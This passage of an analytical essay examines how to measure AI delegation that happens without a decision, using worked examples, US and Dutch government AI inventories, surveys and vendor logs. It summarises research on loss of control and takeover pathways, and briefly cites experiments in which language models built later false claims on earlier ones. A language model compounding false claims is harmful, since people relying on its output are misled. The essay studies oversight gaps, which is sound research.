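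Silence after a notice can be counted if the notice sets a deadline, such as the 30 days Microsoft gave its commercial customers before it activated Anthropic's models. But the count would include both the 850 customers who never considered the matter and the 120 who considered it and were content. A "keep this setting" button would help to tell them apart, though people might press it without reading, and a vendor has little reason to offer one if silence already counts as a yes.

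Renewals have dates and paperwork, so they are fairly easy to count, but the counts are harder to compare. A company that subscribes by the month and never looks at its contract misses 36 reviews in three years, while an equally inattentive company with a three-year contract misses one. An analyst comparing the two would do better to count the months each function ran without anyone considering it.

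A question that nobody raises fails the test, because it makes no sense to ask how many questions the finance committee failed to raise in March. It didn't ask whether a model should approve claims, whether it should approve claims under £100, or whether it should do so at weekends, and the list has no end. With a good comparison, Frey's method can estimate how many questions of a particular kind are missing. A committee can also put a standing item on its agenda, such as "Has any software begun to approve things that we used to approve?" Each meeting that skips the item is then an omission with a date, but this works only for questions that someone has already thought of.

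### Ten sites and one administrator

Even countable omissions can mislead when one person or rule is behind many of them. Suppose that a company has ten sites, and that each has a 0.9 probability of skipping its review of a new function. If a different administrator decides at each site and none affects another, the probability that all ten skip it is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

If one administrator decides for the whole company, it is 0.9.

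| Administrators | All ten sites skip the review | At least one site reviews | Average number that skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 0.35 | 0.65 | 9 |
| Three | 0.73 | 0.27 | 9 |
| One | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 |

The average is the same in every row, but the chance that somebody holds a review is about two in three with ten administrators and one in ten with one. A report that gave only the average would omit this difference, which matters because a site that holds a review may find a problem and warn the rest.

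A survey can also go wrong by treating related non-decisions as independent. Ten skipped reviews under one administrator are a single observation of one person's habits, and a researcher who counts them as ten will be far too confident in her estimate. Separate administrators may also depend on one another without knowing it, for example if they use the same spam filter or work under a contract that they all copied from the same city.

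*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) models another kind of dependence with a Hawkes process, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of new ones. If each incident triggers half a further incident on average, each original incident eventually leads to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 incidents, including itself. The paper cites experiments in which language models based later false claims on an earlier one, and in which planting mistakes in a model's earlier steps made its later steps less accurate. The second effect didn't appear in the tested versions that reason at length before answering.

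The paper is about when a person should hand a project to an AI controller and when she should take it back. She makes both decisions while watching the risk accumulate. At the expenses company, nobody decided to hand over the claims, so nobody is watching for the moment to take them back. The experiments on language models can't show whether skipped reviews also encourage more skipped reviews.

### What the count leaves out

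Gradual delegation is hard to represent as an event in recent models of AI risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) says that gradual loss of control does not come from one agent causing "a single defining event". Its pathway diagrams still require an event, and for this risk it uses "AI displaces human labour". That may be a reasonable choice for a model of the whole economy, but the clerk at the expenses company kept her job, so the model would not include her loss of authority over small claims. Displacement is also really the sum of thousands of changes in different firms over many years, rather than one event.

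The definition of loss of control can exclude such cases from the start. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines it as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. The paper describes passive loss of control, in which important decisions pass to AI systems because of competition and trust, but concentrates on systems that seek power, on the grounds that those consequences are the most severe and the hardest to reverse. By that definition, the expenses model is fully under control because the vendor can predict what it will do and change it at any time, even though the customer has lost control. A paper has to limit its subject, but the lack of passive cases in such a review is not evidence that they are rare.

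*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) includes a separate pathway for delegation, in which consequential authority passes to AI systems, people lose meaningful influence, the realistic means of restoring it disappear, and the loss becomes permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki say that this may happen through accumulated dependence, without a decisive incident, and that each step needs its own argument. They don't estimate a probability for any of it. They stress that delegation alone doesn't lead to the final stage, because people may keep effective rights to decide and other ways of getting the work done.

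A count of unchosen delegations covers only the first step of that pathway, so it can rank organisations in the wrong order. One firm might have 50 functions that nobody chose to delegate, but be able to switch off the AI in all of them in an afternoon. Another might have only one such function, but be in a worse position because the last employee who knew how to do the work by hand has left. A better record would note how long the firm would have to go without each function if the AI were switched off.

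When researchers have no frequencies, they often ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study of 272 participants, a survey in which experts revise their answers after seeing what others said. One of its risk categories covers people delegating key decisions to AI systems. One anonymous expert put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 per cent if things carry on as they are, and at 5 per cent with practical, low-cost precautions, partly because such precautions seldom address gradual disempowerment. The estimate may be sensible, and an analyst could put 0.10 into a fault tree as easily as the generator's 0.005. But the 0.005 came from 1,000 tests, whereas the expert's 10 per cent is not based on a count of demands, and no record of past cases could show whether it is too high.

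Some researchers would not use events to analyze loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reports that part of the literature argues that the classic methods, which calculate the chance that components fail, can't deal with loss of control in complex systems that include AI. One alternative is STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis. The analyst diagrams who controls what and what information each controller gets back, then asks what would happen if a control action were missing, wrong, badly timed or too short.

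In the diagram of the expenses company before the update, the clerk receives every claim and can refuse any of them. After the update, she receives no information about most small claims, so she can't refuse them. The analyst can see this gap at any time, without knowing when it appeared, whose duty it was to prevent it or how many similar companies avoided it. But the diagram gives the analyst no estimate of how common such gaps are.

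She also needs to know how the organisation works internally. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applied such methods to AI developers' own use of agents to write code, do research and manage infrastructure. The operational data weren't public, so the paper took each method as far as the available information allowed and listed what the companies would have to disclose for the analysis to continue.

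The hardest case to count is a clerk who still sees every claim but relies a little more on the model's suggested verdict each month. She has an occasion to decide each claim and records a decision every time, so by the test above she has omitted nothing. Repeated measurement would work better than counting. Suppose she overrules 16 of 200 suggestions in January and only 3 of 200 in June. Either the model has improved or she has stopped checking. The company could find out which by giving her 200 claims in June with the suggestions hidden and comparing her verdicts with the model's. If she disagrees with it on 3, the model has probably improved, but if she disagrees on 16, she still has her own view of those claims and has mostly stopped acting on it.

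## How much delegation happens without a decision

A company can find out fairly easily whether its own clerk still checks a model's suggestions. Measuring how much delegation happens without a decision across a government or an economy is much harder, even with the big public lists of AI systems. The American and Dutch governments have both counted the systems their agencies use. Neither count records who, if anyone, decided that a system should take over a choice a person used to make, so any percentage based on these counts would be a guess.

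An estimate would need a list of the functions AI has taken over, evidence of who authorised each one, and a unit to count in. The choice of unit can greatly change the estimate.

### One organisation, four percentages

Suppose an insurer uses AI for 40 functions, such as sorting post, drafting letters and flagging odd claims. For 10 of them, someone with authority over the work agreed in writing that software should do it. The other 30 have no such record. The insurer therefore chose 25 per cent of its delegation if we count functions, but 80 per cent if we count cases, because the 10 include the busiest functions and handle 80,000 of the 100,000 cases that go through AI each year. Staff handle another 400,000 cases a year without AI.

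| What is counted | Share with no recorded decision | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| AI functions | 30 of 40 (75%) | How often does the insurer's approval process miss something? |
| Cases that AI handles | 20,000 of 100,000 (20%) | If AI handled a customer's case, how likely is it that nobody signed for that function? |
| All cases | 20,000 of 500,000 (4%) | How much of the insurer's work has passed to AI in this way? |
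| Refused claims that AI handled | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | How often does an unauthorised function do a customer serious harm, or at least have the chance to? |

The figure in the last row is high because one of the 30 unrecorded functions closes claims it rates as suspicious. That function handles few cases, but most of them have a bad outcome for someone.

The count by function also depends on how functions are divided. Suppose one of the 10 approved functions is an office assistant that drafts letters, summarises reports, sorts email and does five other jobs. Counting these jobs separately brings the total to 47 functions. If the approval covered all eight jobs, 17 of the 47 functions (36 per cent) have a recorded decision. If the approver was thinking only of drafting letters, 10 do (21 per cent).

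None of these figures yet allows for bad records. A manager may have signed a form without reading it, and a team may have talked a function through properly at a meeting where nobody took minutes. Let r be the share of functions with a recorded decision, s the share of those records that nobody thought about, and u the share of unrecorded functions that somebody did decide on. Then

share actually chosen = r(1 − s) + (1 − r)u.

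If 3 of the 10 forms went through unread and the insurer's staff had in fact agreed on 6 of the other 30 functions, correcting the records raises the share by function from 25 to 32.5 per cent (0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.325). But if the 3 functions with unread forms handle 60 per cent of the AI cases and the 6 with unrecorded agreement handle only 5 per cent, the same corrections lower the share by case from 80 to 25 per cent. Someone who knows that the records are wrong in both directions therefore can't tell whether the total is too high or too low without knowing which functions are recorded wrongly.

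### What American agencies report

Most US federal agencies must list their AI uses every year for the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 total at 3,611, up 105 per cent from 1,757 in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives a rise of 69 per cent to much the same total, which implies about 2,100 uses in 2024. The two evidently use different counts for 2024.

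Some of the growth only reflects better reporting. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA went from 18 entries to 425 after it started listing research projects, and its spokeswoman said there had been no major change in actual use. By Brookings' figures, NASA accounts for more than a quarter of the government's increase. The total also includes retired systems and planned ones that haven't taken over anything yet. Where agencies gave a stage of development, nearly 60 per cent of uses were still pilots or plans.

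OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists 20 common uses of AI in ordinary commercial software that an agency may report collectively, once for all its offices, on the grounds that reporting every use individually would be impracticable. The exception is any use that counts as high-impact. The list includes setting reminders and unlocking phones, but also prioritising incoming email, ranking helpdesk tickets, summarising long reports and writing first drafts of documents. Those last four can influence which matters reach a person and what she signs. They are also the functions most likely to arrive in an update to software the agency already has.

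The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) shows what an inventory still contains under this rule. The commission found no AI uses to report apart from those in commercial products. For each common use, the inventory gives a yes or no, a product such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, and a range for the number of users, such as 1–100. OSHRC's *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025), from a small agency that hears workplace safety disputes, has the same columns. Neither form has a field for who agreed to the function or when it was switched on.

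A single line can also cover many people. An OMB official told FedScoop that more than three quarters of the major agencies had given at least 10,000 employees a chatbot. A researcher counting lines would give one of those chatbots the same weight as a model that three engineers use.

The full form for other uses is longer, but it has no field for who decided on the delegation either. OMB regards a use as operational if it is being "actively authorized or utilized", so a function that somebody approved gets the same label as one that people just started using. The closest the form comes to recording a decision is a question about whether the use has an Authorization to Operate, which is an official's formal acceptance of a computer system's security risks. That decision is about the system, not about delegating work to AI. If an official cleared a records system in 2021 and the vendor added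 an AI function in 2025, the agency could presumably still answer yes. A researcher who counted every yes as a decision to delegate would overestimate how many such decisions were made.

She could partly correct for this if the form, which already records when each use became operational, also recorded when the official authorised it. She could then compare the dates and at least phone about any use that began years after its authorisation.

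Agencies have to report extra information about high-impact uses, including whether they tested the system beforehand and whether anyone independent reviewed it. Brookings found that some of this information was missing for more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses in full operation. That might mean that agencies didn't do the tests, or that they did them but didn't report them. GAO, Congress's audit office, had already told 15 agencies in an audit to correct or complete their inventories.

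The definition of high-impact AI also misses some delegation. Under the Biden administration, the stricter rules applied to AI that could "control or significantly influence" certain outcomes. The Trump administration narrowed this to AI that serves as "the principal basis" for them. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that 32 had lost the stricter label, more than half of them because the agency said the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. The 32 included FBI systems that sort threats for field offices. An official who approves whatever a system ranks first can honestly say that the decision was hers. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to establish whether AI was part of the process at all. That test would also measure delegation better, because it would include people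 who have kept their formal authority but lost much of their real authority.

### What Dutch auditors asked

For *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), the Algemene Rekenkamer (the Netherlands Court of Audit) asked 70 government organisations to list their AI systems and say whether they had made a documented assessment of each one's risks. All 70 replied. They listed 433 systems, of which 120 were in use, 167 were on trial, 141 had ended and 5 had no known status.

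Only 22 of the 433 systems were in the country's public register of algorithms. Many of the other 411 were experiments or had been shut down, and the rules didn't require every system to be registered, so a system's absence doesn't mean it was hidden. An organisation can also approve a system after discussing it and never register it. The register is therefore very little help in working out how many systems anyone decided on.

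The risk assessments are better evidence. Of the 287 systems in use or on trial, organisations said they had assessed the risks for 132 and had not for 81. They didn't know for the other 74, so the true share assessed could be anywhere from 46 to 72 per cent. *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit's English summary, reports that organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of their systems. That figure counts the "don't knows" as "noes", whereas organisations said no for 28 per cent.

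The "don't knows" still matter, because if nobody in an organisation can say whether it assessed a system it is running now, either the people who knew have left or the question never came up. Even among the systems that organisations themselves rated as high-risk, a third had no assessment.

The presence or absence of a risk assessment doesn't reliably show whether an organisation decided to delegate. Some organisations had deliberately postponed the assessment until a trial was over, which is a choice. Others had done only a quick scan for privacy problems, which a privacy officer can complete without asking whether software should do the job. The auditors didn't check the quality of any assessment, or whether the lists were correct and complete.

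Of the 287 systems, the Dutch organisations had built 115 entirely themselves and bought 83, and most of the rest were joint projects. Somebody must have decided to build the 115, but these figures may overstate how deliberate Dutch delegation is, because an organisation can only list the systems it knows about, and it is more likely to know about those it built. In the American inventory, outside contractors had a part in 72 per cent of the fully deployed uses for which such details were given. One Dutch organisation told the auditors that computer systems increasingly have an AI component, and that the chance of bringing in AI without knowing it was becoming real. Any AI it had already brought in that way would be missing from its list.

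Later Dutch figures suggest that deliberate searches find more algorithms. The economics ministry, Ministerie van Economische Zaken (2025), reported that a task force at one of its agencies had identified 38 algorithms, only 9 of which had been published. The justice ministry, JenV (2025), wrote that it and the asylum ministry had published 3 high-risk AI systems and 11 other high-impact algorithms, and still had to publish 7 and 11 more, respectively. In August the Dutch government (2025) said that registrations were rising quickly, that ministries had agreed to register all their high-risk systems by the end of the year, and that it was considering making registration compulsory. A fuller register would improve the list of functions more than the evidence of who authorised them, because an official can register a system without knowing how it came to be used.

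### Asking the staff

The Dutch audit left out anything civil servants did with AI on their own initiative. An employee who pastes a complaint into a free chatbot and sends whatever comes back has delegated the reply, but this won't appear in any list of the organisation's systems. A survey could detect it, though the results depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

Workers could answer yes to the question "Have you used an AI tool at work that your employer hasn't approved?" for different reasons. One may have broken a ban, which means her employer did decide and she ignored that decision. Another may work for an organisation that has no policy and so has made no decision. A third may not know that the IT department has approved the tool. A headline figure for unsanctioned use would combine all three. It would also include people who only had a chatbot fix their spelling, which delegates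 no meaningful choice.

This makes the figure too high as a measure of unchosen delegation, but other errors make it too low. People may not admit to breaking a rule, particularly if the survey arrives from their employer's address. And nobody can report a function she doesn't know about. The clerk at the expenses company would truthfully answer that she uses only approved software, since the company did approve it, years before it began approving claims. (Who pays for the survey matters too. A firm that sells software for detecting unapproved tools has an obvious use for a high number.)

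A better survey would ask about a task and not mention AI until later. The researcher might ask 50 managers who decides whether a claim below £200 gets paid, and then look at what the software does. If 30 of them say "the clerk" and the software has been paying those claims since spring, at least those 30 haven't knowingly accepted the arrangement. The other 20 may have chosen it or may have noticed it afterwards, so the researcher would need to ask them when they found out and whether anyone had consulted them.

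### What a supplier's log contains

Suppliers know more about their customers' settings than anyone could learn from a survey. Business software often logs changes to settings, with the administrator's name and the time, but the log has no entry for a setting that stayed the same.

Suppose that a vendor switches on a new function for 500 customers. After a year, the log records that 40 of them turned it off and another 15 turned it off and then on again. The function is still running for 460 customers, but only those 15 have a logged action showing that they chose it. If only logged actions count as choices, 97 per cent of the 460 delegated without choosing to. But some of the other 445 must have opened the settings page, read it and closed it without changing anything, and others probably discussed the function by email, where the vendor can't see it. The log therefore undercounts choices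 among customers who kept the function, though it is about right for the 40 who turned it off.

Usage data, by contrast, would overstate consent, because all 460 customers count as active users. Explicit approval is better evidence, but still limited. Users of Claude Code approved nearly all of its permission prompts, and Anthropic inferred that many users weren't reading them.

Vendors could produce a better estimate from data they already have. When Anthropic changed Claude Code's default, it treated people who had picked a setting differently from people who never had, so its software could evidently tell the two groups apart. If vendors published the number of customers in each group for every function that makes or approves decisions, researchers would have an upper limit on how many had made a choice in the product itself. The true number could be lower, because some people may have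 clicked on a setting only to see what it did. Vendors have little reason to publish these figures, which would mostly draw attention to how many users had never expressed a preference.

Public release notes are easier to get, but they date only the supplier's side of a change.

### Records that would allow an estimate

An organisation could measure how much of its own delegation happened without a decision by adding a few columns to the kind of inventory that American agencies already fill in. For each function, it would record which decision the software makes or drafts, who made that decision before, how many cases it handles in a year, and who authorised the change and when. The form would have to accept "nobody" and "don't know", because people who are required to enter a name will enter one even if nobody authorised the change. For the same reason, the authorisation should be supported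 by a document from before the function started, since a later approval shows only that someone noticed the function once it was running.

Writing the functions down is cheap. At two hours per function, the insurer with 40 functions would need 80 hours, or £3,200 if an hour of staff time costs £40. Finding the functions is harder, and the ones nobody chose to delegate are the most likely to be missing from the record.

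One way to estimate how many are missing comes from biologists, who count fish by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. The IT department lists every AI function it can find, and an interviewer independently compiles another list by talking to staff. Suppose that the lists have 28 and 20 functions, with 14 on both. Staff found 14 of the IT department's 28, so if their list is equally good at finding everything else, their 20 functions are half of the total and the insurer has

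28 × 20 / 14 = 40.

The two lists together contain 34 different functions, so an estimated 6 are on neither. The true number is probably higher, because conspicuous functions tend to be on both lists and obscure ones on neither.

The insurer could also start from its cases instead of a list of functions. A researcher would draw 300 cases at random, find out what settled each one, and look for whoever authorised it. This gives the count by case directly and can reveal functions that nobody had thought to list. The sample would have to come from all incoming cases, including those filtered out before they reached staff. At an hour per case, the work would take 300 hours, nearly four times as long as the inventory. The sample would also provide less information than 300 unrelated cases, since half of it might trace back to one function and one authorisation.

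For a national figure, a statistical office could do the 80-hour inventory at 100 randomly chosen organisations. If the share of chosen functions varies between organisations with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the average would be accurate to within about 5 points either way. That is 8,000 hours of work, or roughly £320,000, plus the cost of persuading organisations to take part. (All these prices are illustrative. The expensive part in practice may be the lawyers.)

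The alternative is to make every organisation keep such records permanently, but that might not work as well. A Dutch organisation complained to the auditors that developers already spent a lot of time accounting for AI systems instead of building them. American agencies left required fields empty for most of their riskiest systems, and they might leave an extra one empty too. A trained interviewer working with a small sample would probably produce better figures than a compulsory form that people rush to finish before a deadline. But the sample wouldn't help the organisations outside it, and a permanent record has a use besides statistics, because somebody has to look at each function to fill it in.

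Delegation without a decision is hard to measure because asking about it can prompt a decision. If an interviewer asks who authorised a claims model, for example, the finance director may well authorise it afterwards. After Johnson and colleagues interviewed city employees about buying AI, some of the cities revised their purchasing practices. Researchers therefore have to record how things stood before the interview. A second survey of the same organisations will find more decisions, partly because the first survey prompted them.
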